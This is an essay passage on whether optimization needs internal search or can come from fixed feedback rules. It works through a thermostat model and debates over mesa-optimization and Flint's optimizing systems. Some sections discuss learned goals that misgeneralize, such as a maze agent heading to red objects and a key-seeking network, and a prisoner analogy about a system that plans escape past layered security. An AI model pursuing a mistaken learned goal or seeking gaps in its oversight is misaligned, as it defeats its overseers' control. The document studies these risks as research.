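# Whether Optimization Requires Explicit Search or Can Come from Fixed Rules

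## The question, with a thermostat as the example

In mathematics and engineering, optimization means making some quantity as large or as small as possible, such as by finding the shortest route through a set of towns or the machine setting that wastes the least fuel. Computer scientists usually mean a procedure that takes in a problem and puts out the best answer it can find. People also use the word more loosely, as when they say that evolution optimizes organisms or that a thermostat optimizes the temperature of a room. In this looser sense, optimizing means pushing the world towards a particular condition and keeping it there. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) separates the two uses: a system may count as an optimizer because it solves a computational optimization problem, or because it optimizes its environment.

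Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an agent is, disagree about whether the second kind of optimizer has to contain the first. *Optimization*, a wiki entry from Dovetail, a research group in the field, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the possible states. The entry adds that researchers agree that the concept is important but disagree about what it is.

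A thermostat can hold a room near 20 degrees by reading the temperature and adjusting a heater. A program can do the same by trying different heater settings and keeping the best one. Only the program considers alternatives, and the disagreement is over whether both optimize.

### A room and a heater

The *state* of a system is whatever one needs to know about it now in order to work out what it does next. In a much simplified room the state is a single number, the air temperature T in degrees Celsius. Heat leaks out through the walls in proportion to the difference between indoors and outdoors, and a heater puts heat in:

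dT/dt = −0.1(T − T_out) + u

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes, in degrees per hour. T_out is the outdoor temperature, and u is how many degrees per hour the heater would add if no heat leaked out. With the heater off, a room 10 degrees warmer than the outdoors initially cools at one degree per hour.

The *target*, which engineers call the setpoint or reference, is 20 degrees. A *disturbance* is an outside influence that pushes the controlled variable away from its target, such as cold weather or an open door. The *controller* is the part of the system that senses the variable and acts on it. In this room it follows the rule

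u = 0.9(20 − T)

so that each degree of shortfall brings 0.9 degrees per hour of heating. This is a *fixed feedback rule*: an unchanging mapping from what the device senses, and perhaps a small memory, to an action, computed without comparing candidates. The whole computation is one subtraction and one multiplication.

Household thermostats tend to be cruder. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, opens with a thermostat that turns a furnace fully on a little below the setpoint and fully off a little above it, so that the temperature saws up and down around the setting. The proportional rule smooths this out and makes the arithmetic easier. (It also calls for cooling whenever T rises above 20, since u then goes negative, but in weather colder than 20 degrees the room never settles up there.)

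To find where the room does settle, put the rule into the equation:

dT/dt = −T + 18 + 0.1 T_out

The room temperature settles at T = 18 + 0.1 T_out, which is 18 degrees when it is 0 outside and 19 when it is 10 outside. Without the heater, the room would settle at the outdoor temperature, so the same change in the weather would move it by 10 degrees instead of 1.

The room also recovers from brief shocks. Suppose the room has settled at 18 degrees and someone opens a door until the temperature falls to 12. Once the door closes, the gap between the room's temperature and 18 shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every hour, so the room is back to 15.8 degrees after one hour and 17.7 after three. An *attractor* is a set of states towards which a system evolves from a wider set of starting states, and that wider set is called the *basin of attraction*. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin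 of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows to the lowest point. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heated room has an attractor at 18, and in the idealized equation every starting temperature lies in its basin.

The unheated room also has an attractor. It drifts towards the outdoor temperature from any starting point, only ten times more slowly than the heated room returns to its own resting temperature. Having an attractor therefore does not distinguish the thermostat. The heater and its rule make the room return faster and, more importantly, make its resting temperature change less with the weather.

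### Why the room stops short of 20

A simpler heater would ignore the thermometer and run at a constant u = 2. When it is 0 outside, the room settles at the desired 20, but when it is 10 outside, the room settles at 30. Engineers call this *open-loop* control because the controller does not use a measurement of the variable it controls. A *closed-loop*, or feedback, controller does use one. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, defines feedback as an interaction in which each of two connected systems influences the other. With a thermostat, the room's temperature determines the heater's output, and the heater changes the room's temperature.

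Pearson's numerical example of a car's cruise control shows the same tradeoff. An open-loop controller set to 65 miles per hour holds exactly 65 on a level road but drops to 60 on a 1% slope. A strong feedback controller holds about 64.4 on the level road, and the slope slows it by only 0.05 miles per hour. Feedback is slightly less accurate under the conditions the designer planned for, but much more accurate under other conditions.

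The small standing error persists because the rule would shut the heater off at exactly 20 degrees, and the room would begin to cool. At 18 degrees indoors and 0 outside, the room loses 1.8 degrees per hour through its walls, and the 2-degree shortfall makes the heater supply 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which balances the loss. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives the general formula. When the target changes, the fraction of the change left uncorrected is 1/(1 + k·P), where k is the controller's *gain* (its response per unit of error) and P is how far the process eventually moves per unit of steady input. One extra degree per hour of heating eventually warms this room by 10 degrees, so the fraction is 1/(1 + 0.9 × 10), or one tenth. The room therefore stops short of 20 by a tenth of the gap between 20 and the outdoor temperature.

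A higher gain shrinks the error. At k = 9.9, the room would reach 19.8 degrees. The idealized room is stable at any gain, but real heaters and sensors respond late, and a strong correction that arrives late overshoots. In a process with three such lags in a row, Åström and Murray show errors of 50%, 33% and 17% at gains of 1, 2 and 5, with more oscillation at each higher gain. At a gain of 8, the system becomes unstable.

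The usual remedy is to give the controller a memory. Let it keep a running total z of the error, and let the heater respond to the total as well:

u = 0.9(20 − T) + 0.2z, where dz/dt = 20 − T

While the room is below 20, z grows and the heating grows with it. The temperature can settle only when z stops changing, which happens only at T = 20. When it is 0 outside, z settles at 10, which supplies the 2 degrees per hour that the walls lose. When it is 10 outside, z settles at 5. This added part is the *integral term*. Åström and Murray prove that it works under weak assumptions. If the heater's output and the error both approach constant values, the running total must level off too, which it can do only if the error goes to zero. The proof does not require the room to obey a linear equation like the one above.

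The guarantee holds only if the system settles. In this room, an integral coefficient above 0.25 makes the temperature oscillate before it settles. In rooms with lags, too large a coefficient can prevent it from settling at all. The guarantee also covers only constant disturbances. If the outdoor temperature rises by one degree an hour, z has to keep falling to compensate, and the room stays half a degree too warm for as long as the rise lasts.

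This kind of control is common. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in China's Guangdong Province, in which 94.4% of the controllers combined a proportional term with an integral one.

### The same room under a search program

A program could replace the thermostat. It stores the room equation and a list of six heater settings (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5), and it reads an outdoor thermometer. For each setting u, it calculates the temperature at which the room would settle, T_out + 10u, and how far that is from 20. Then it picks the setting with the smallest distance. When the outdoor temperature is 0, the six predictions are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 degrees, so the program picks u = 2. When the outdoor temperature is 10, it picks u = 1.

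The distance from 20 is the program's *objective function*, a function that scores outcomes or candidates and is to be maximized or minimized. The program uses *explicit search*, which means that it generates or represents several candidates, scores them by a criterion and chooses by the scores. Useful search programs usually have too many candidates to check them all. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) uses simulated annealing as its typical case. This algorithm constructs one candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries again, over many rounds, before it outputs a single choice.

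The table gives the temperature at which the room settles under each arrangement. In the last column, an open window doubles the leak from 0.1 to 0.2, but the program still uses the old equation.

| Arrangement | 0 outside | 10 outside | 0 outside, window open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heater | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Constant heating, u = 2 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Proportional rule | 18 | 19 | 16.4 |
| Proportional rule with integral term | 20 | 20 | 20 |
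| Search over six settings | 20 | 20 | 10 |

The search program does badly with the window open because it never reads the indoor thermometer. It is open-loop with respect to the room's temperature, so its choice is only as good as its equation. If it read the indoor temperature, re-estimated the leak and searched again every hour, it would recover, given a longer list of settings. A chess program does something similar when it searches again after each of its opponent's replies. Searching is independent of using feedback, and a device can do either, both or neither.

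### What "fixed" means

Being fixed does not distinguish a device that follows a rule from one that searches, because a search program runs fixed code too. The instructions that loop over six settings stay the same from day to day, just as the 0.9 does. Seen from outside, the whole program is also an unchanging mapping from outdoor temperature to heater setting.

When the program runs, it produces several possible settings, scores each one and uses the scores to choose between them. The thermostat does none of this when it applies its rule. It subtracts the measured temperature from 20, which compares a reading with a target, not one possible action with another. Even an on/off thermostat, which has only two possible actions, does not score them. It checks which side of a threshold the reading is on.

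Any rule can be rewritten as a search, so rewriting the thermostat's rule this way doesn't show that the thermostat searches. For any reading T, the output 0.9(20 − T) is the value of u that minimizes the squared difference between u and 0.9(20 − T). Dovetail's *Defining optimization* lists a related puzzle among its difficult cases. Given any trajectory of any system, one could argue that the system was optimizing for that exact outcome. The definition of explicit search avoids this problem because it depends on the steps that occur inside the device, and the thermostat never holds two values of u and selects one.

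### Behaviour, mechanism and origin

Much of the argument over thermostats comes from failing to distinguish what a system does, how it does it and how it came to be built.

*Behaviour* is what the system does, including what it would do in other circumstances. The table above describes behaviour. The integral controller and the search program behave the same in the first two columns, and only the open window distinguishes them. Observed behaviour can also suggest the wrong target. Someone who watched the proportional thermostat only on days when it was 0 outside would conclude that its target was 18. A thermostat also holds the temperature steady only at its own location. Pearson describes one set to 68°F in a living room beside a roaring fire, while someone working in the study is uncomfortably cold.

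*Mechanism* is the computation that produces the behaviour. To learn about it, we have to look inside the system, or at least test it in situations where different computations would produce different behaviour.

*Origin* is the process that put the mechanism there. An engineer may have chosen the gain of 0.9 by trying 0.4, 0.9 and 1.9, which leave a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of the disturbance uncorrected, watching for oscillation and keeping the best compromise. That would have been an explicit search by the engineer. Or the engineer may have copied the number from a manual. The thermostat runs the same way in either case. Demski notes that effective controllers very often come out of a search process, and he counts evolution as one. So the fact that a search produced a device does not show that the device itself searches. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) build their account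 on this point in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, and distinguish what a system was optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for.

Two people can agree about every number in the table, the wiring and the engineer's notebook, and still disagree about whether the thermostat optimizes, because they disagree about which of these facts should decide whether the word applies. That is partly a choice of vocabulary, but it matters because people draw conclusions from the label, such as that the system has a goal or that it will find a way around an obstacle nobody planned for. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether there was a generally accepted threshold between the two or whether the distinction depended on the observer. The reply was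 that this is still an open research question.

People have proposed four answers. Hubinger and colleagues hold that an optimizer must search internally for options that score high on an objective represented inside the system, which a thermostat does not do. Others hold that a system is an optimizer if it reliably reaches a target from many starting points and despite interference, however it works inside. Demski thinks both sides are describing something real, and divides optimization into two kinds, selection and control. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Optimization*, treats optimization as a viewpoint we take on a process when its outcome is easier to predict if we suppose that something has forced it towards a target.

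## The view that an optimizer must search internally

Hubinger and colleagues wrote their definition for machine learning, where the usual model is a neural network. A neural network computes outputs from inputs using many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Engineers write down an objective function, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network scores well on it. Because the trained network may act on rules of thumb or run a search of its own, Hubinger and colleagues wanted a definition that distinguishes these cases.

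### The definition and its parts

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a search space for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The search space is the set of candidates, which may be outputs, plans, strategies or *policies* (rules for what to do in each situation). For the program that heated the room by search, it was the list of six heater settings. The system also has to search the candidates for good ones, although it need not examine them all or find the best. It must itself contain the standard it judges them by, as the room program contained the distance from 20 degrees.

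A system can meet this definition without succeeding at its task. With a window open, the search program let the room fall to 10 degrees, but it still counts as an optimizer because it picked the setting that scored best according to its outdated equation. The thermostat with an integral term kept the room at 20 degrees but does not count as an optimizer. The authors intend this result, because they define an optimizer by the algorithm it physically runs, not by its inputs and outputs.

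### Bottle caps and livers

A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but Hubinger and colleagues deny that it optimizes for that outcome, because it runs no optimization algorithm. The example comes from Daniel Filan's post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), which criticizes a family of definitions that includes, by Filan's account, those of Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Under these definitions, a system optimizes an objective function to the extent that the function's value is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random.

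A lid screwed onto a bottle of water passes this test, because without it, or with a hole in it, the water would probably evaporate or spill. The definition therefore counts the lid as an optimizer, though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed to hold water in. Filan admits that this counterexample isn't very compelling. Yudkowsky can exclude the lid because it is simpler to describe it as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer.

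Filan's other case, his liver, has no such simple description. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would die and stop earning money, leaving his bank balance much lower. With the rest of his body fixed, he can hardly imagine anything the liver could do to raise the balance much further. The liver therefore passes the test, even with the added simplicity requirement. Yet it seems wrong to say that it optimizes his bank balance, and more accurate to say that it breaks down toxins, makes proteins and helps with digestion.

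One reader suggested saying only that things like the liver and the lid are "downstream" from an optimizer, since evolution made one and a person made the other. Filan replied that natural selection would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

He later found cases where the comparison test errs in the other direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In the heated room, suppose a second copy of the search program stands ready to take over if the first one stops. Removing the first copy would then make no difference to the temperature, so by the comparison test the first copy optimizes nothing, even though it searches as before.

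These cases count heavily against defining optimization by the difference a system makes, but they give less support to the internal-search view. Filan concluded that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, ideally so that someone could check the code before running it, but he did not have such a definition. A definition can also use only behaviour without relying on a single comparison. For example, another reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including hostile ones. Flint later gave Filan a behavioural answer that also relies on what happens under interference.

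### Optimizing and having been optimized

A designer optimizes a bottle cap, but the cap does not optimize anything. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not generally optimize anything when it labels a picture.

An optimizer sometimes produces another optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the *base optimizer*, and if it produces a model that searches, they call that model a *mesa-optimizer*. (They use *mesa*, for one level below, as the opposite of *meta*.) The *base objective* is the criterion that training uses to select between models, and the *mesa-objective* is the criterion that the mesa-optimizer uses to select between its own possible outputs.

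"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms for reproductive success, and plants carry out heuristics that it selected. Humans also make plans to pursue their own goals, so they can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers, and can decide not to have children.

The danger comes from this gap between objectives. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze and 0 otherwise. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that goes to red things gets the same reward as one that goes to doors. In new mazes with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might fail completely, or it might go to the blue doors. The worrying possibility is that it expertly navigates to the red objects, because then its skill has carried over to the new mazes but its objective is wrong.

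*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework* objects that a base objective ranks whole systems while a mesa-objective ranks one system's actions, so it is unclear what it means for them to agree. The comparison makes sense in the maze, because both objectives can score where the agent ends up. Where there is no such common outcome to score, the framework needs more explanation.

### Why the authors look inside

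One might accept all this and still define optimizers by their behaviour. Filan suggested a version of this to Hubinger on his podcast, AXRP (2021), saying it might be easier to reason about behaviour alone, since training mostly selects for behaviour and researchers could say little about what happens inside networks. Hubinger agreed that training selects for behaviour, but answered that a model with the right objective, one with the wrong objective and one with only heuristics all do the same things until conditions change, so researchers can't tell them apart by their behaviour in training.

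Which of them training produces therefore depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendency to settle on one kind of model over another when both perform equally well. These biases act on the model's internals. Suppose a network learns to get through a single long maze. It could store every turn, which takes a long description, or a general method for finding paths, which takes a short one. Hubinger and colleagues infer that training with a strong enough preference for short descriptions might produce a path-finder even if it only ever used one maze. A penalty on running time would instead favour answers worked out during training. Both models behave identically in that maze, so a purely behavioural definition gives no way to say which is more likely. The best argument for the structural definition is that it lets Hubinger and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer.

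They also argue that varied environments favour search. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few simple rules, but chess has too many positions for a separate answer to each. In their simplified model, an environment has N kinds of situation, each requiring a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining possibilities in half. It can spend these bits on tuning the policies directly, in which case each situation gets a share of 1/N. Or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation. The best choice of x is the one that maximizes

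(P − f(x))/N + x

"Risks from Learned Optimization" does not specify f(x), the bits of optimization each situation gets when training spends x of its P bits on search. Suppose for illustration that f(x) = √x and P = 10,000. With N kinds of situation, the best x is then N²/4. With two kinds, search adds 1 bit per situation to about 5,000 bits from direct tuning. With 200 kinds, training does best to spend everything on search, which yields 100 bits per situation, where tuning alone would yield 50.

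The argument relies heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. A thermostat handles many kinds of weather with one rule, so N is 1 for its task, and the model gives no reason to build a search. The argument applies to tasks like chess, where no known short rule covers every case.

### A thermostat, gradient descent and a chess program

The thermostat fails the definition because it does not search. When Filan asked about thermostats, Hubinger called them "a little bit of an edge case" because he was unsure whether something so simple even has a *behavioural objective*, meaning the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. By that loose standard, anything has one. For example, it is true but useless to say that a bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

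*Gradient descent*, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, is the authors' standard example of a base optimizer. It starts with some parameter values, calculates which small change would reduce the error fastest, makes that change and repeats. To minimize (w − 3)² from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, it moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and continues towards 3. Its search space is the set of possible parameter values and its objective is the error. The simplest version uses the slope at the current candidate to construct the next, without comparing candidates and keeping the better one. It therefore qualifies as an optimizer only if "searching" includes improving one candidate step by step, and the proportional thermostat also reduces an error step by step. One difference is that gradient descent works on trial values in a computer's memory, while the thermostat's intermediate temperatures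 are the actual temperatures of the room.

Under this view, a conventional chess program is an optimizer because it generates possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and chooses a move by the scores. Playing a game well is not enough. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, clearly behaved as if it was trying to win. But Hubinger guessed on the podcast AXRP that it consisted mostly of heuristics, with little search and no very coherent objective inside, which would mean it was not an optimizer.

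### What "explicitly represented" excludes

Many thermostats have a dial or a stored number for the desired temperature. Demski points out in *Selection vs Control* that such thermostats represent their target explicitly, and that a guided missile might represent its objective, track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by formula. Even if a target alone is not an objective function, the thermostat also calculates 20 − T, which comes close to a score for the current temperature. Requiring an explicit objective therefore does little to exclude the thermostat. Requiring search does exclude it, because the thermostat never applies that calculation to an outcome it might bring about.

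For neural networks, the word "explicitly" matters more, and the paper does not define it. Filan tested the term with a deliberately silly maze program. A variable named "my_utility" holds the path's length, and another named "my_maximizer" holds a function that minimizes because of a programmer's mistake. The program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that its objective is the negative of what the variable name suggests, so he identifies an objective by its role in the computation rather than its label. Matthew Barnett reads the word more strictly and counts an objective as explicit only if someone could easily extract it. A network could meet Hubinger's standard but not Barnett's, and humans may not meet Barnett's either.

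### Whether the term is too narrow

In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Barnett argues that humans are the standard example of mesa-optimizers, yet most of what they do involves no explicit optimization. In his view, the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, after heuristics have done most of the selecting. He gives the artificial example of a small network in a game of chests and keys, which moves towards a key if it sees one and otherwise follows the wall. The network can end up pursuing keys for their own sake when its designers wanted something else, without any internal search. Barnett prefers the term *malign generalization*, which covers cases where a system that learned to do one thing does something else in use, with results worse than complete failure.

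The network does pick the action with the highest output number, and one could insist that this is a search. Barnett treats this step as trivial. The definition does not settle the question clearly, because it does not specify when a list of numbers counts as scores on an objective and when it is just the output of a heuristic.

The researcher Wei Dai asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett answered in January 2020 with a simulated lunar lander trained only on red landing pads. The lander follows a few fixed rules, such as which thruster to fire harder when red ground is to the left, and these rules steer it competently into a red crater. Hubinger accepted that simple cases like this exist, but he still thought, with considerable uncertainty, that a system needs optimization to become capable enough to pose a serious risk.

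Another reply to Barnett compares three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, Carol would leave only if she found an open door, and Bob lives like Carol but spends an hour a day planning his escape. Five layers of security that each work 90% of the time have a 99.999% chance of holding Carol, but they won't reliably hold Bob, who will look for a moment when all five fail together. On this argument, a system that searches only occasionally can be nearly as dangerous as one that always does, so it hardly matters that most human behaviour is habit. This is a good answer to the point about humans, but it doesn't help with the key-seeking network, which never searches.

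Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it, which makes sense on almost any account of goals. Rohin Shah, another participant in the discussion, also wanted people to worry about systems that behave as if they had the wrong goal, whether or not they contain an explicit search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but notes in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

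Whether optimizers are defined by internal search affects how researchers look for dangerous models. If dangerous models contain a search, researchers might be able to find the objective inside and read it. Hubinger hoped to use this to break models into understandable pieces. If the models are bundles of heuristics, they may not contain such an objective.

In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) thought a network was unlikely to contain a separate "optimizer module", because networks of the kind then in use pass information through a fixed number of layers, which makes it awkward to repeat one procedure many times. They compared a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a sophisticated search and relies on heuristics, many of them learned from earlier, slower searches. They predicted, for example, that a language model would use different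 internal circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm could handle both. Mesa-optimization would then increase gradually, with no clear starting point. Some readers disagreed, and one argued that a network with enough layers might well learn a standard step-by-step algorithm for a small optimization problem.

A later review of *Risks from Learned Optimization* reports similar doubts from Richard Ngo, who finds it unclear what internal search means in a neural network, and from Tom Everitt, who would also count systems that don't search as optimizers. The reviewer wanted someone to rebuild the paper's arguments without assuming that optimizers search internally.

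### The term in 2026

Some recent work still uses "mesa-optimizer" in its original sense. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) applies it to a model that performs an optimization itself, for instance by planning, rather than memorizing a good output for each situation. *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise ties the word to learned algorithms with their own internal search. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, defines search as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. It calls a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The researchers found that the network contains plans and a model of how moves change the board, but only "sort of a value function".

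Researchers who design networks for text and other sequences use the word differently. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) cites two papers by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, a 2023 paper on "mesa-optimization algorithms" in transformers, the standard design for language models, and a 2026 paper on a network called MesaNet. In these papers, the inner optimization is a fitting procedure. As the network reads a sequence, it adjusts an internal predictor to match what it has read so far. This can satisfy the 2019 definition, with candidate predictors as the search space and accuracy as the objective, even though the network does not steer anything outside itself.

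## The view that reliable convergence on a target is enough

Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the search program that let the room fall to 10 degrees is an optimizer, and the thermostat that held it at 20 is not. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, instead asks whether a physical system reliably ends up in a particular condition, by whatever means. He would apply this test to the room, heater and thermostat together.

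### Target, basin and perturbation

Flint calls a system an *optimizing system* if it tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it on the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. The target set can have many members. For example, a ball in a valley with several dips may come to rest in any of them, and a nudge may change which one. The word "target" doesn't imply that anyone intends the result, and Flint leaves open whether optimization needs intentions.

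One of his examples is a building crew sealed in a chamber with food, lighting, materials and a blueprint for a house. The contents of the chamber will tend towards an arrangement that includes the house. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day. The chamber stops tending towards that arrangement if someone scrambles its atoms so thoroughly that no workers are left.

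Flint's definition does not require dividing a system into a part that optimizes and a part that gets optimized, such as workers and bricks, because he thinks many systems converge reliably without a separate part that makes them do so. He also differs from Yudkowsky by looking at whether a system recovers from interference rather than at how improbable its outcome is.

### Overwriting the square root of two

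Flint's clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by using gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2, or about 1.414. The program starts at x = 1, calculates the slope 4x(x² − 2), subtracts a thousandth of the slope from x, and repeats until the slope is almost zero. At x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. Close to the answer, each step removes 1.6% of the remaining error, and the program stops after about 1,300 steps.

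Suppose that after 500 steps someone uses a debugger, a tool for inspecting and changing a running program, to replace the estimate with 5. The slope there is 460, so the next estimate is 4.54, and the program continues down to √2. It keeps no record of the old estimate and doesn't need one. Few programs recover like this. If someone overwrote a central variable in a web server while it was answering a request, the server would probably crash or send back something wrong.

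Flint puts every number the computer can store into the basin. For the code as he prints it, this is too generous:

| Value written over the estimate | What the program then does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Returns to √2 |
| −1 | Settles at −√2, where the function is also zero |
| 0 | Stops at once, because the slope at 0 is zero |
| 20 | Jumps to −11.84, then settles at −√2 |
| 25 | Makes larger and larger jumps until the numbers overflow |

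When the estimate is above about 22.4 or below about −22.4, each step moves it further from zero. A more careful programmer would fix most of this, but the example still works if the target set includes both roots and the basin is described as roughly the numbers between −22.4 and 22.4, excluding zero. As Flint points out, the program is also robust only to changes in the estimate. If someone sets the step size to zero, the estimate never moves again.

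Under the internal-search view, gradient descent qualifies as optimization only if improving a single candidate step by step counts as search. Flint's definition includes it either way.

### Three ways to compare optimizing systems

*Robustness* is how many aspects of a system one can disturb, and how severely, before it stops moving toward its target. *Duality* is how far one can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is whether a very small change can give the system a different target and still leave it an optimizing system.

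Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. The ball still rolls to the bottom if someone moves or pushes it, but not if someone turns it into a cube. It is hard to retarget because no tiny change to the ball or the valley will reliably send it somewhere else.

Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the system can now get past obstacles that would have stopped a rolling ball. He concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the ball alone near the weak end. But the robot also makes the system vulnerable in new ways. Changing one bit in its memory might disable it, and reversing a sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suspects that being able to retarget a system this way has something to do with what people mean by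 an agent.

His tree is robust in a different way. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may sprout a new trunk if cut off at the base. Yet Flint cannot find an engine in it. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist, but it isn't a part of the tree that drives its growth. DNA is a better candidate, but every cell has its own copy, damage to a few copies makes little difference, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Retargeting the tree, for example to change the shape of its leaves, would require editing the genes in all its cells at once.

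Duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an artificial intelligence. Flint agreed with a reader who pointed out that a well-built AI should survive losing a server or having some data corrupted, and would still be the engine.

### The thermostat and its dial

The heated room fits the definition. With or without the integral term, the thermostat brings the room back to its resting temperature after someone opens a door. A real room has a smaller basin than the idealized one because a heater at full power can offset only a limited amount of heat loss.

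The room is also fairly dualistic. The temperature still recovers if someone opens doors or moves the furniture, or if the weather changes, but cutting one wire ends the recovery. The dial makes the system retargetable. When it is 0 outside, turning the dial from 20 to 22 moves the resting temperature of the integral version to 22, and that of the proportional version from 18 to 19.8. Making the thermometer read 2 degrees too low has the same effect as turning the dial up by 2. A more powerful heater doesn't change the resting temperature, at least for the integral version, which still settles at 20 if it settles at all.

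### Billiard balls and a satellite

Flint denies that a billiard table with several balls bouncing around it is an optimizing system, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. That conclusion depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "every ball has stopped", friction brings it about from any start, even after a nudge. When a reader raised the billiard table in the comments, Flint granted that it does qualify in a sense, much like a ball on a hill.

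Flint contradicts himself about satellites. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because after a push it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Later in the essay he says that a target can also be a *limit cycle*, a loop of states that a system approaches and then repeats, and he gives a satellite in orbit as the example. The first claim is correct for a satellite that only coasts, because a limit cycle has to draw in nearby paths.

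A thermostat that switches its furnace fully on or off is a better example of a target cycle. Whether the room starts too cold or too warm, its temperature ends up following the same sawtooth pattern around the setting. A satellite with thrusters that correct its orbit is another example.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Filan's bottle cap is a problem for definitions that compare the world with and without an object. Flint compares the target with the basin instead. If the target is "all the water is inside the bottle", the basin is no larger than the target, because the cap doesn't bring back a water molecule that someone moves outside.

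Flint grants that a person working to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and that the system would stop working without the person's liver. But he rejects the question of whether the liver is the optimizer, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion. The liver is necessary, and he thinks there is nothing further to find out about whether it is the "locus" of optimization.

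Filan replied that he does regard a liver as an optimizer, since it reliably performs its tasks and keeps various quantities stable. He had denied only that it optimizes its owner's income. Flint's definition also counts the liver as an optimizer if the system is the liver and the blood it regulates. But the definition gives no rule for assigning the larger system's target to one of its parts, and Flint would say that no such rule exists.

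### A solver that never converges

John Wentworth, another researcher in agent foundations, objected that some optimizers don't converge on anything. To minimize (w − 3)², a program can derive a formula for the slope, 2w − 6, set it equal to zero and solve for w = 3. This solves the optimization problem exactly, without gradually improving a poor answer. But if someone changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program outputs 4 and never corrects the error.

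The example is equally awkward for the internal-search view, because the solver doesn't generate or score candidates. It optimizes only in the sense that it takes an optimization problem as input and outputs the solution.

Flint replied that such programs are rare in practice, because algebraic methods are often numerically unstable and people use iterative ones instead. He overstates this, since standard software routinely solves systems of linear equations by direct elimination. He also argued that an algebraic method often contains an iterative one. The quadratic formula, for example, needs a square root, which the computer may find by successive approximation. Wentworth answered that this inner process optimizes something else, since it converges on a square root while the program as a whole minimizes the original function.

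Another reader tried to fit the solver into Flint's definition by considering the memory location that stores its answer. That location can start with any value and ends with 3, which looks like a broad basin and a small target. Wentworth objected that this is true of any program that produces a definite output. The reader accepted that nearly every program would then be an optimizing system, but Wentworth wanted a definition that explains why the solver optimizes in a much stronger sense than an arbitrary program does, and this one can't. A third reader, Kenoubi, would use "maximizer" for anything that finds the highest value and "optimizer" for anything that improves step by step. This resolves the disagreement over terms but concedes that Flint has defined only one of the two.

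Wentworth also mentioned a program that tests many options in parallel and picks the best. It searches, but it doesn't improve gradually either. The program that scored six heater settings works in much the same way. If someone changes the stored score for u = 2 before the program chooses, it picks a worse setting.

A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* proposed that everything that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense, but not the reverse. Wentworth disagreed, because a search relies on a model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything outside the computer. The room with the open window is an example. The reviewer could defend the claim by treating the computer's memory as the system, since the memory does reach the answer the program was searching for. But then whether the program counts as an optimizing system depends on whether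 one looks at its memory or the room.

### Whether the definition only restates "attractor"

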